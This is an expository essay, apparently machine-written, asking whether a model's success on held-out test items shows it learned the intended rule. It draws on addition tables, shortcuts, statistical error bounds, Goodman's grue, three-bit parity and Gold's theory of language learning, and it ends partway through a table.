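# Whether held-out tests show that a model has learned the rule behind its data

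## What a held-out test is and what it is meant to show

A held-out test evaluates a machine-learning model on examples it did not see during training. The tester divides a dataset in two, gives the model one part to learn from and scores it on the rest. Benchmarks built on this division appeared in the late 1950s, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They became the norm after the American defence research agency DARPA adopted them in the late 1980s to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this history in more detail.

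Test items are held out for the same reason that teachers do not set last week's worked examples as the exam. If a student has already seen the questions, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) points out, memorising and learning explain a good mark equally well. The same problem arose in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), where AI agents wrote and rewrote a program for labelling recordings of Quran recitation. In that paper's first study, an improving score could mean a better algorithm or more memorised test items. In the second, the agents worked on 151 items and the experimenters scored the result on 107 others.

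Many people conclude from a high score on items a model never saw that it must have found the rule that produced them. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a strand of work on language models that tests whether a model learned the intended task in the intended way. Researchers in that strand treat failure on new items as proof that it did not. It is harder to say whether success proves that it did. The question matters because people can rely on a model's unchecked answers if it has found the rule, but not if it has found a substitute, however well it scored.

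### A table with missing cells

An addition table has the digits 0 to 9 along the top and down the side, and each of its hundred cells contains the sum of its row number and column number. Suppose a tester blanks out a few scattered cells, no two of them touching, and gives the table to some learners. The cells they can read are the *visible data*, and the blank cells are the *held-out items*. A *rule* is a compact procedure that gives the correct output for every input in a stated domain, including inputs never shown. The *intended rule* is the one the tester used to fill in the table, here "add the row number to the column number", and its domain is all pairs of digits.

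One learner stores every visible cell and looks it up on request, so it has no answer for a blank one. If it must guess, its best choice is 9, the most common sum in the table, which is right about one time in ten. A second learner copies the nearest visible cell, or the one on the left if there is a tie. It gets every blank wrong, because moving one step along a row or column changes the sum by exactly one. A third learner adds the two numbers and gets every blank right.

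| Blank cell | Correct sum | Stores cells | Copies the nearest cell | Averages the neighbours | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4, alone | 7 | no entry | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 + 8, alone | 14 | no entry | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 + 9, alone | 18 | no entry | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| 7 + 7, inside a large blank block | 14 | no entry | 11 | no neighbours | 14 |

The storing learner *memorises*. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses a definition by Feldman under which an example counts as memorised if the model gets it right only when the training set contained it. As a number, with $D$ for the training set and $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer to input $x$ with correct output $y$:

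$$\mathrm{mem}(x,y) = P(\hat{y}=y \mid D) - P(\hat{y}=y \mid D \text{ without } (x,y))$$

Ignoring lucky guesses, the storing learner gets 1 for 3 + 4 and the adding learner gets 0. The copying learner also gets 1, because when 3 + 4 is visible, the nearest cell is 3 + 4 itself.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses size as another sign of memorising. A stored addition table needs 100 entries for one-digit numbers and 10,000 for two-digit numbers, while the schoolbook method of adding columns and carrying stays the same length. Real models may both memorise and learn rules. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) compared networks' accuracy on rule-governed examples with their accuracy on random material that had no rule to find. Early on, accuracy on the training examples was roughly the sum of accuracy on unseen examples and accuracy on the random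 material, as expected if the networks were learning the rule and memorising at the same time.

Copying the nearest cell is a crude form of *interpolation*, which means predicting a new item from its similarity to stored examples, without computing the rule. A fourth learner, a slightly better interpolator, averages the visible cells directly above, below, left and right of a blank and rounds to the nearest whole number. For 6 + 8 those cells hold 13, 15, 13 and 15, and the average is 14. This learner gets every isolated blank right except 0 + 0 and 9 + 9, so it scores 100% on most scattered sets of blanks without adding a row number to a column number. Feldman's measure would not detect this either, because the learner still answers 14 when 6 + 8 is removed.

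Averaging works here because sums change smoothly across the table. Some researchers pick tasks whose answers do not. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, used binary arithmetic, where a small change in the input can flip every digit of the output (6 + 1 is 0111, 7 + 1 is 1000). Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, chose a rule that gives every nearest neighbour of the hidden item the opposite answer, so predicting from similarity is provably wrong.

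In a *random split*, the tester chooses the blanks by chance, so the held-out items come from the same distribution as the visible data. In a *structured split*, the tester withholds a chosen kind of item, such as longer inputs or unseen combinations of known parts. For example, the tester could blank all 25 cells of the table in which both numbers are 5 or more. The adding learner would get all 25 right, but the averaging learner would get none right, because no blank has visible cells on both sides.

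Hupkes and colleagues recount that language processing researchers usually split their data at random for decades. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, mention an obvious alternative, training on short sentences and testing on long ones. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes small models that were trained on two-digit sums and tested on three-digit ones. An extra test set wrote small numbers in the three-digit layout (049+007), so that the researchers could distinguish errors caused by the layout from errors in the arithmetic. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that there is no one right way to split data, and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

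A *shortcut* is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on the visible data, and often on the held-out items, but differs from it elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Suppose the tester prints only the 55 cells whose sum is 9 or less and draws the blanks from those. A learner that adds and then keeps only the last digit gets every blank right, but given 6 + 8, it answers 4 instead of 14.

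Longer sums leave more room for shortcuts. *Learning to Execute* (2014), on a network that predicted the output of short programs, lists two ways to do well at addition without the real algorithm: adding digit by digit while ignoring the carries, or memorising all sums of two-digit numbers and cutting longer numbers into two-digit pieces. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the cutting trick to make training examples, and states that it works exactly when no carry crosses from one piece into the next. So 1234 + 1122 correctly gives 23 and 56, but 1278 + 1145 gives 23 and 123, when the true sum is 2423. With random four-digit numbers cut in half, the trick succeeds just over half the time. The network in *Learning to Execute* was trained and tested on the same distribution, and the researchers said they did not know how far its method was from real addition.

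### Where the learning happens

A model can receive visible data in training or in its prompt. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its answers fit the examples. In a prompt, the examples are text that comes before the question, and the weights don't change. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), the language model Gemma-2-2b receives a prompt with two solved sums, 15 + 85 = 100 and 65 + 12 = 77, followed by 43 + 90 without the answer. The solved sums are the visible data, and 43 + 90 is the held-out item.

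A right answer there is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the two sums, because its training data already included plenty of addition. Giving it more than two solved sums made only a marginal difference. This result is consistent with the idea that the model uses the examples to identify the task and learns nothing about addition from them, but it does little to prove that idea. Testing whether a model learns from the prompt requires a rule that is not already in its weights, which is hard to guarantee. Models now train on huge crawls of the web, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay notes that evaluators neither know nor control what data a model was trained on.

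### Pairs, procedures and statements

"Having the rule" could mean different things. A learner could hold the addition rule as a set of input-output pairs, which is just the completed table. *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* remarks that mathematics students now learn to think of functions this way, "forgetting the algorithm". A learner could also hold the rule as a procedure. Counting on from the larger number and adding columns with a carry are different procedures that produce the same table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) likewise distinguishes functions as rules of computation from functions as sets of ordered pairs. Finally, a learner could hold the rule as a statement, such as "add the row to the column", that it can produce when asked.

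Applying a rule and stating it are different abilities, and a person can have one without the other. English speakers apply the grammar of their language whenever they talk, but can rarely say what its rules are. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* discusses what sort of knowledge it could be. A pupil, on the other hand, can recite the rule for carrying and still get the sums wrong.

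Most held-out tests record only a sample of a model's input-output pairs. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) uses "generalisation" for three things: the process of building a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of that rule to new data. A held-out score measures how well the model applies its rule, but the tester has to infer what the rule is and how the model learned it.

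The pairs can sometimes rule out a procedure. A learner that gets 3 + 4 right and 4 + 3 wrong, for example, is not adding. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites similar failures in large language models that were good at ordinary addition but did poorly with unfamiliar symbols or changed their answers when the two numbers were swapped. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) calls five-digit addition a simple task for leading models, but reports evidence both that models generalise and that they use something like a lookup table. A literal table of five-digit sums is unlikely because it would need ten billion entries, but a combination of smaller memorised pieces is much harder to rule out.

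### Three questions behind one score

One question about a held-out test is whether its answers follow from the rule. If the answer key gives 3 + 4 as 8, a learner that adds loses a mark for correctly answering 7. If the blanks held throws of a die, no rule would help anyone fill them in. Someone who already knows the rule can check this by working out the blanks and comparing the results with the printed answers.

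The informed observer's success does not show that the visible data single out the rule, because the observer did not get the rule from the visible cells. In the table that shows only the 55 small sums, every visible cell fits both ordinary addition and clock addition, which starts again from 0 after 9. For 6 + 8, ordinary addition gives 14 and clock addition gives 4, and nothing in the visible cells favours either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe more generally, in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, that two predictors can fit the same training data, have comparable guarantees for similar data, and disagree elsewhere. A learner that settles on ordinary addition does so because of some preference it had before it saw the table. If the tester had clock addition in mind, that preference leads the learner to the wrong rule, and ordinary addition is the shortcut.

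A model can score 100% on a held-out test without using the rule, as the averaging learner shows. Something similar happens in trained models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two identical networks to turn English questions into database queries, but withheld the list of database fields from one of them, so that it had to memorise. That network still named the right fields 94% of the time on unseen data, though an examination of its internal workings showed that it broke the basic rules of the task. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites work on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles in which models that produced the correct grid often failed the intermediate steps towards it. This evidence is a little weaker, because a model might reach the grid by a sound method that the scorers had not considered.

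Freiesleben and Zezulka write $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$ to express that a measurement $M$ supports a larger inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. If the inference is that the model has found the rule, the assumptions must include that the rule determines the hidden answers and that no other rule the model could have learned would have scored as well. The inference depends mostly on the second assumption, which the score alone does not support. Under much milder assumptions about how the tester drew the items, the score can support an estimate of how often the model will be right on more items of the same kind.

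## What a score on a random held-out sample proves

Success on held-out items counts as evidence because data one hasn't seen is much harder to fit than data one has. *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (Huegerich, 2025) gives the example of a pupil who weighs a three-pound dumbbell eight times in a day, on a balance that reads to a tenth of a pound, and gets 3.0 every time. She could draw any number of curves of weight against time of day that pass through all eight points but swing wildly in between. If she picks one of these curves before the ninth weighing, it has about a 1 in 100 chance of matching that reading. Its chance of matching three new readings in a row is about one in a million, while a flat line at 3.0 matches all three.

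This works only if she chose the curve without knowing the later readings. Once she has them, she can draw a new wild curve through every point. If someone offers such a curve as a successful predictor, Huegerich replies that nobody could have picked it without information about the answers.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters that a theory came before the data it fits. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as *accommodating* data if someone designed it to fit them, and as *predicting* data if it fits them without having been designed to. By this definition, it doesn't matter when the data were collected. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein, but many philosophers say that general relativity predicted it, because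 Einstein seemingly did not use it to build the theory. Held-out items are also predictions in this sense, because the model does not learn from them, even though the tester usually has the answers before training starts.

William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed, and John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Keynes reasoned that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the theory more credible. On this view, a theory's credibility depends on its fit with the data and whatever else supports it, regardless of whether the theory or the data came first.

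Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a dishonest scientist who secretly collects data, adjusts her theory to fit, and then publicly "predicts" the data she already has. If only fit matters, her lie is irrelevant to the evidence for her theory. A developer who trains a model on the test items and reports the result as a held-out score does much the same thing, and few people would consider that lie irrelevant to what the score shows.

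Still, accommodated data can be excellent evidence. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), Deborah Mayo gives the example of computing a class's average exam score from the list of its scores. The claim about the average is built to fit the data, but it could hardly have fitted if it were false. Mayo argues that the important thing is how severe a test is. A test is severe if a hypothesis would probably have failed it, had the hypothesis been false.

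A thought experiment in Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) supports the opposite conclusion. One person watches 99 coin flips that look random, recites the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 flips before the first one, also ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions turn out right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. A guesser would get 99 flips right about once in $6 \times 10^{29}$ attempts, so it is far more likely that the second person has a reliable method. Maher counts the fact that someone predicted the flips as part of the evidence, so he can accept that support depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence.

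In Marc Lange's version of the example, the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. It hardly matters who saw them in advance, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. The same is true of the addition table when a pupil writes down the rule "add the row to the column". A teacher can check that rule against all hundred cells, so it doesn't matter which ones the pupil saw. A trained network is more like the person who predicted the random-looking flips. Nobody can read its rule directly, so we have to use its success on unseen items as evidence about the rule.

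Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the difference in *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents of a dataset, such as measurement errors, along with its pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers on all of it. Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else is known. One can compare the theories directly with the Akaike criterion, which rewards fit and subtracts a penalty for the number $k$ of adjustable parameters:

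$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the theory}) - k$$

If both scores are available, knowing that Penny predicted what Annie accommodated adds nothing. If nobody knows what the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit.

The two sides therefore disagree less about trained models than they seem to. Someone who thinks that only fit matters could ignore the split between training and held-out data if they could inspect the model's rule, but they usually can't. Even Robin Collins, who wrote a paper against the value of prediction, grants that a successful prediction can tell us something about the structure of a theory. Held-out tests also have an advantage that Dellsén claims for accommodation. Scientists who collected their data before they had a hypothesis can't have skewed the data to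 suit it. Likewise, if a tester fixed the answers before training, they can't have been chosen to favor the model.

### The guarantee from a perfect test score

A held-out score also supports a numerical claim. Suppose training is over and the model follows a fixed rule that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, counting each input by how often the tester's random draw produces it. The model gets one random item right with probability $1-p$. The probability that it gets $m$ independent items right is

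$$(1-p)^m \le e^{-pm}$$

A model with error rate $p$ has at most an $e^{-pm}$ chance of a perfect score on $m$ randomly drawn items. This bound equals 5% when $p$ is $\ln(20)/m$, or about $3/m$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 items. A perfect score on 1,000 items is therefore evidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.3%, because any model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving it.

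Testers report this as an error rate of at most 0.3% "with 95% confidence". The 95% describes the method. If a model's error rate is higher than 0.3%, the method will wrongly certify it less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how plausible such a low error rate was before the test.

The formula has no term for the model's size or how it learned, so a lookup table, a shortcut and a true adder all get the same bound for the same perfect score. The bound holds only if the tester draws the items independently from the distribution the claim is about, and the model's rule does not depend on them. It does not hold for training items, because a model that has memorised them always gets them right, whatever its error rate elsewhere.

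The bound also leaves room for rare errors, even when a model scores 1,000 out of 1,000. Suppose a model correctly adds every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, except that it answers 57 + 68 with 126. It is wrong on 1 of 10,000 possible inputs, and it passes the test with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%.

| Random held-out items, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a rule wrong on 1 input in 10,000 gets a perfect score |
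|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A rare error can cover a whole kind of input. For example, a model might add numbers from 0 to 99,999 correctly except that it loses any carry that starts in the units column and has to pass through all four others. It answers 12,345 + 87,655 with 0 instead of 100,000. Such a carry needs units digits that sum to at least 10, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do, and digits that sum to exactly 9 in each of the other columns, as 10 of the 100 pairs do. This happens about once in 22,000 random sums. The model gets about 450,000 different sums wrong, all for the same reason, and still passes a test of 1,000 random items without an error about 96% of the time. In Mayo's terms, the test is severe for a rule that is wrong on 1 input in 100, which would pass about 4 times in 100,000, but it barely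 tests this model's rule.

### The guarantee from a short rule

Some learners have a guarantee without any held-out items. Yang and colleagues present a standard theorem about a learner that considers every rule that fits its $n$ random samples and picks the shortest. To measure length, one fixes a language for writing rules as strings of 0s and 1s before seeing the data, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. Short descriptions are then scarce: at most $2^k$ rules have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. If the learner picks a rule of $k$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

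$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the learner picks a rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$. The proof begins, like the calculation for the test, with the fact that one fixed rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ samples with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. But the learner chooses its rule after seeing the samples, and with so many candidates, some bad rule might fit them by luck.

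The proof deals with this by dividing the accepted risk among the rules, giving a rule of $k$ bits the share $\delta \times 2^{-k}$. Setting $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound above. The restriction on the language ensures that the sum of $2^{-k}$ over all rules is at most 1, so the shares add up to at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no rule in the language both fits the samples and exceeds its own bound. The intended rule also fits the samples, so the learner's choice cannot be longer than the intended rule, and the bound still holds with the intended rule's length as $k$.

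Suppose the intended rule takes 100 bits, and the aim is an error rate of at most 1% with $\delta = 0.05$. Then $100 \ln 2$ is 69.3 and $\ln 20$ is 3.0. Their sum, 72.3, divided by 0.01 gives about 7,230 samples. A tester could certify the same 1% for a finished model with about 300 held-out items. Choosing among as many as $2^{100}$ rules, or about $10^{30}$, requires the other 6,930 samples. One more bit doubles the number of candidate rules and adds only 69 samples.

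The rule's fit to these samples is pure accommodation, because the learner selected the rule to fit them. The samples still support the rule, because the learner was limited to short rules in advance. This agrees with Hitchcock and Sober's suggestion that accommodation is defective only when it lacks a guard against overfitting.

The theorem is much less useful for a large network if every parameter counts towards the network's length. A network with a million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits, and the bound would require about 1.1 billion samples for an error rate of 1%. A shorter description of what the network does may exist, but someone would have to find it. Ordinary training also does not search for the shortest rule. The held-out test needs only 300 items, whatever the size of the network.

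### An average over the inputs drawn

Both guarantees limit how often a model is wrong on inputs drawn the same way as the samples, but they do not identify its rule. The rule that gets only 57 + 68 wrong would fit all 7,230 training samples about half the time, and whether the learner then picked it would depend on the length of the rule's description. In the table that shows only sums up to 9, ordinary addition and clock addition both have an error rate of zero, so no number of random samples from those cells could distinguish them.

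An average can also hide a complete failure on rare inputs. The model that loses long carries has an error rate of about 0.005% on random sums, but someone who asks it only for sums like 12,345 + 87,655 will get a wrong answer every time. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs *covariate shift*. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, where the best line for one range of inputs is not the best for another. If the shift is mild, the old score still limits how high the error rate can go. If no input becomes more than ten times as common, for example, the error rate can grow at most tenfold. But if most of the new inputs are of a kind that the test almost never drew, the score gives almost no information about how the model will do on them.

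Huegerich considers a rule under which the pupil's dumbbell weighs 3 pounds until 11 p.m. and 9 pounds afterwards. Every reading she takes before bedtime agrees with this rule, including any she holds out. He answers that the part about 11 p.m. has never affected a prediction anyone checked, so the simpler rule without it should get the credit. This is a sensible way to choose between two written rules, but it does not help to find out which one a network has learned. A network that had learned the longer rule would answer 9 at midnight.

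Preferring simple rules does not guarantee that a model learns the intended one either. Yang and colleagues show that the shortest rule that fits the training data can be a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Del Giudice (2024) similarly warns scientists against using models built for prediction to explain what they predict. Such models are often deliberately biased and unrealistic, because that helps to prevent overfitting. Since their biases can differ, two models may predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations.

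## When the visible data determine the hidden answers

An *informed observer* already knows the rule and can fill in blanks that the visible cells do not determine. *Discovery from partial data* means working out the rule using only the visible cells and one's prior assumptions. On some tests, the informed observer scores 100% while everyone else can expect to do no better than guessing.

### Green and grue

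The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If that time is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." The first predicts that an emerald first examined tomorrow will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

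Anyone can build a rival rule for any finite set of data by keeping all the visible answers and changing a hidden one. Huegerich's rule that the dumbbell weighs 9 pounds after 11 p.m. is an example.

The definition of "grue" mentions a time, which makes the word seem contrived, but Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" is "grue" with the colours swapped. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", an object is green if it is grue and someone examines it before midnight, or if it is bleen and nobody does. For that person, the definition of "green" mentions a time. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. That is a fair description of what people do, but it doesn't prove that the habit leads to true predictions.

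Machine learning researchers usually accept Goodman's point and reply that no learner works from the data alone. A learner considers only some rules, or gives some rules more weight than others before it sees any examples. Its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the visible data equally well is its *inductive bias*. A hidden answer is *identifiable* within a class of rules if every rule in the class that fits the visible data gives the same answer.

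With weights instead of a strict class, the answer becomes a matter of odds. Suppose $f$ and $g$ are two exact rules that both fit the visible data $D$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(f \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

The data eliminate the rules that do not fit but leave the odds between the remaining rules unchanged. Algorithmic probability, a well-known way to set the starting weights, favours whatever has a short description. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) gives the example of a string of a million zeros, which is easier to describe than many much shorter strings. Suppose clock addition takes 10 bits more to describe than ordinary addition, and each extra bit halves a rule's weight. Then the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of ordinary addition both before and after the learner sees the 55 small sums. Goodman's problem recurs in the choice of description language, because a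 different language could give clock addition the shorter description.

### The parity of three bits

The *parity* of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its table has only eight entries, so we can count every possible rule. Suppose the tester shows seven of the entries and hides the answer for 111.

| Input | Parity | "Exactly one bit is 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
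| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 (hidden) | 1 | 0 |

Each of the eight inputs has two possible answers, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible functions. The seven visible entries eliminate 254 of them. The remaining two differ only on 111. The informed observer confidently answers 1, but nothing in the seven entries favours 1 over 0.

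The rival rule here is a natural one, unlike "grue". It outputs 1 when exactly one of the three bits is 1, and many people who saw the seven entries would probably think of it before parity. Puzzles that show a few examples and ask for the next answer also often have several valid rules.

Now suppose the learner considers only *affine* functions, which add up some of the bits, possibly add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 2:

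$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = c + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + a_3x_3 \pmod 2$$

Each of the four coefficients is 0 or 1, so there are 16 affine functions. The entry for 000 shows that $c = 0$. The entries for 100, 010 and 001 then show that $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are all 1. Only parity is left, and for 111 it gives $1+1+1 = 3$, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2. "Exactly one bit is 1" is not affine, so this learner cannot select it. The visible entries determine the hidden answer if the function must be affine, but not if it can be any of the 256 functions.

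Every affine function belongs to a much larger class, the 128 functions with an even number of 1s among their eight answers. Within this class too, any seven answers determine the eighth. Three of the visible answers are 1, so the hidden answer must be 1. But the other 128 functions have an odd number of 1s, and within that class the hidden answer must be 0. A weak assumption can be enough to determine the hidden answer, but it has to come from something other than the seven visible answers.

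A learner can favor the affine functions without being certain that the rule is one of them. Suppose it divides half of its confidence equally among the 16 affine functions and the other half equally among all 256 functions. Parity then starts with a probability of $1/32 + 1/512$, or 17/512, and "exactly one bit is 1" starts with 1/512. Both functions fit the seven visible entries, so the odds between them stay at 17 to 1. Since only these two functions are left, the learner can now answer 1 with 94% confidence. The data raised the probability of parity from 3% to 94% entirely by eliminating the other 254 functions.

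In this table, 111 has the answer 1, but the three inputs that differ from it in one bit (110, 101 and 011) all have the answer 0. Changing one bit always changes the parity, so copying the answer of the nearest entry fails whichever entry the tester hides. The hidden rule in Gray's experiment has the same property. Guessing the most common visible answer also fails. The full table has four 0s and four 1s, so hiding any entry leaves its answer in the minority.

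### How many entries are enough

Within the affine class, the learner needs fewer than seven entries. Each of the first three visible entries halves the number of affine functions that still fit, from 16 to 8, then 4, then 2. The last two functions agree on one of the five remaining inputs and differ on the other four, so seeing any of those four determines the rule. If the tester picks the fourth entry at random, it determines the rule four times out of five. This means that 56 of the 70 ways to choose four entries out of eight determine the affine rule.

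In the other 14 cases, two affine functions fit the visible entries and disagree on every hidden one. For example, if the visible inputs are 000, 001, 010 and 011, the first bit is always 0, so a learner can't tell whether the rule uses it. If the learner guesses, it will get either all four hidden answers right or all four wrong.

| Visible entries | Functions that still fit, out of 256 | Affine functions that still fit, out of 16 |
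|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4 |
| 3 | 32 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 in 56 choices, 2 in the other 14 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |

The gap between the two classes grows quickly with the number of bits. A table for 20 bits has 1,048,576 entries. In the affine class, 21 well-chosen entries determine all the others, but in the class of all functions, even 1,048,575 entries do not determine the last one.

The three-entry case also shows that the visible data can determine a hidden answer without determining the rule. If the visible inputs are 000, 001 and 010, their answers establish that $c = 0$ and that the last two bits count, but not whether the first bit does. The answer for 011 is 0 either way. If the tester holds out only 011, the learner gets a perfect score even though the data leave the rule undetermined.

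### Valid strings from an unidentified language

Mathematicians have studied the same difference in languages. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner can identify a language from examples of valid strings. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes his model as a game. A language is any set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and lists its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. After each string the learner names a language from the list, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if every guess is correct from some point on.

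Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even for simple families such as the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain the difficulty with sets of integers instead of strings. In a slightly simpler version of their example, the candidates are "all integers from 0 upward", "all integers from −1 upward", "all integers from −2 upward" and so on, plus "all integers". The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and onward. At some point the learner must guess "from 0 upward", because that would be the right answer if the adversary continued like this forever. Once it does, the adversary adds −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward". Then the adversary adds −2. If this goes on forever, the adversary lists every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner keeps going back to wrong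 guesses.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages allow identification. Each language needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any of the language's proper subsets on the list, and the learner needs a procedure for listing these sets. "All integers" has no tell-tale here, because a finite set whose smallest number is −5, for example, also fits inside "all integers from −5 upward".

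A valid string can never refute a guess that is too broad. Johnson (2004) describes how this contributed to an argument about children, who supposedly hear valid sentences but get little information about which ones are invalid. According to that argument, an innate ability must keep them from settling on too broad a language. Gold's theorem supports the need for some restriction or some extra information, but it does not show that the restriction is innate or specific to language.

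Learners in most held-out tests have an advantage over Gold's learner because they see inputs paired with outputs. The pair "3 + 4, 7" eliminates every rule that gives any other answer for 3 + 4. With pairs, a learner can go through a list of candidate rules and use the first one that fits every example so far. If the right rule is on the list and every input eventually appears, the learner will reach that rule and keep it. But the learner can't determine when it has reached the right rule, and any real test comes after a finite number of examples, possibly before that point. A language model trained on ordinary text is closer to Gold's learner, since text consists mostly of valid sentences and seldom marks anything as invalid.

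Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner has to output a string from the language that the adversary has not shown yet, rather than name the language. They proved that a single algorithm can eventually do this without error for any list of infinite languages that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, including the lists that defeat Gold's learner.

Their simplest illustration has two candidates, the language of all strings and the language of strings with even length. Suppose the adversary shows only strings of even length. However many it shows, the learner can't tell which language it is, because a string of odd length might come next. But a learner that outputs only new strings of even length is right from the first step, whichever language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the set of strings that belong to every candidate consistent with the examples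 the *closure* of the examples. The validity of these strings is identifiable, like the answer for 011 above.

Sometimes the closure contains nothing new, and the learner has to risk an invalid string. After $t$ examples, the general method takes the first $t$ languages on the numbered list and discards any that lack one of the examples. Among the rest, it looks for *critical* languages, each of which is contained in every remaining language before it, and it outputs a new string from the last critical one. Any language listed before the true one that lacks some string of the true language is discarded when that string appears. Once all of these are gone, the true language is critical, and every later critical language is contained in it. From then on, the learner outputs only valid strings as long as the first $t$ languages include the true one. In general, it cannot find out whether it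 is drawing them from the whole true language or from a small part of it.

A test that asks a model for new examples and checks only that they are valid would give this learner a perfect score, even where Gold proved that identifying the language is impossible. Most held-out tests are harder because the tester chooses the question. The learner that outputs strings of even length cannot determine whether a particular string of odd length is valid, and a tester could discover this by asking about one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend their result to prompts, where the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner has to complete it, but the learner can still choose the safest completion.

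A tester can close some of this gap by checking how much of the language a model can produce. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied learners that see randomly drawn examples and must avoid invalid strings while still being able to produce every valid string they have not seen. They proved that, for most collections of languages, no generator in a large class can do this. The class includes models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The task becomes possible for any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on if the learner also sees examples of invalid strings. Passing a test of both coverage and validity therefore requires something much closer to knowing the language than passing a test of validity alone.

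### Three yardsticks for a score

A tester can compare the model's score on a particular test with three others: the informed observer's score, the best score a learner could expect from the visible data given a stated class of rules, and the score of a baseline that uses no rule, such as guessing or copying the nearest example. The table gives all three for three-bit parity, when the tester chooses the visible entries at random and the learner initially treats all 16 affine functions as equally likely.

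| Visible entries | Informed observer | Best expected score, affine class | Guessing | Copying the nearest entry |
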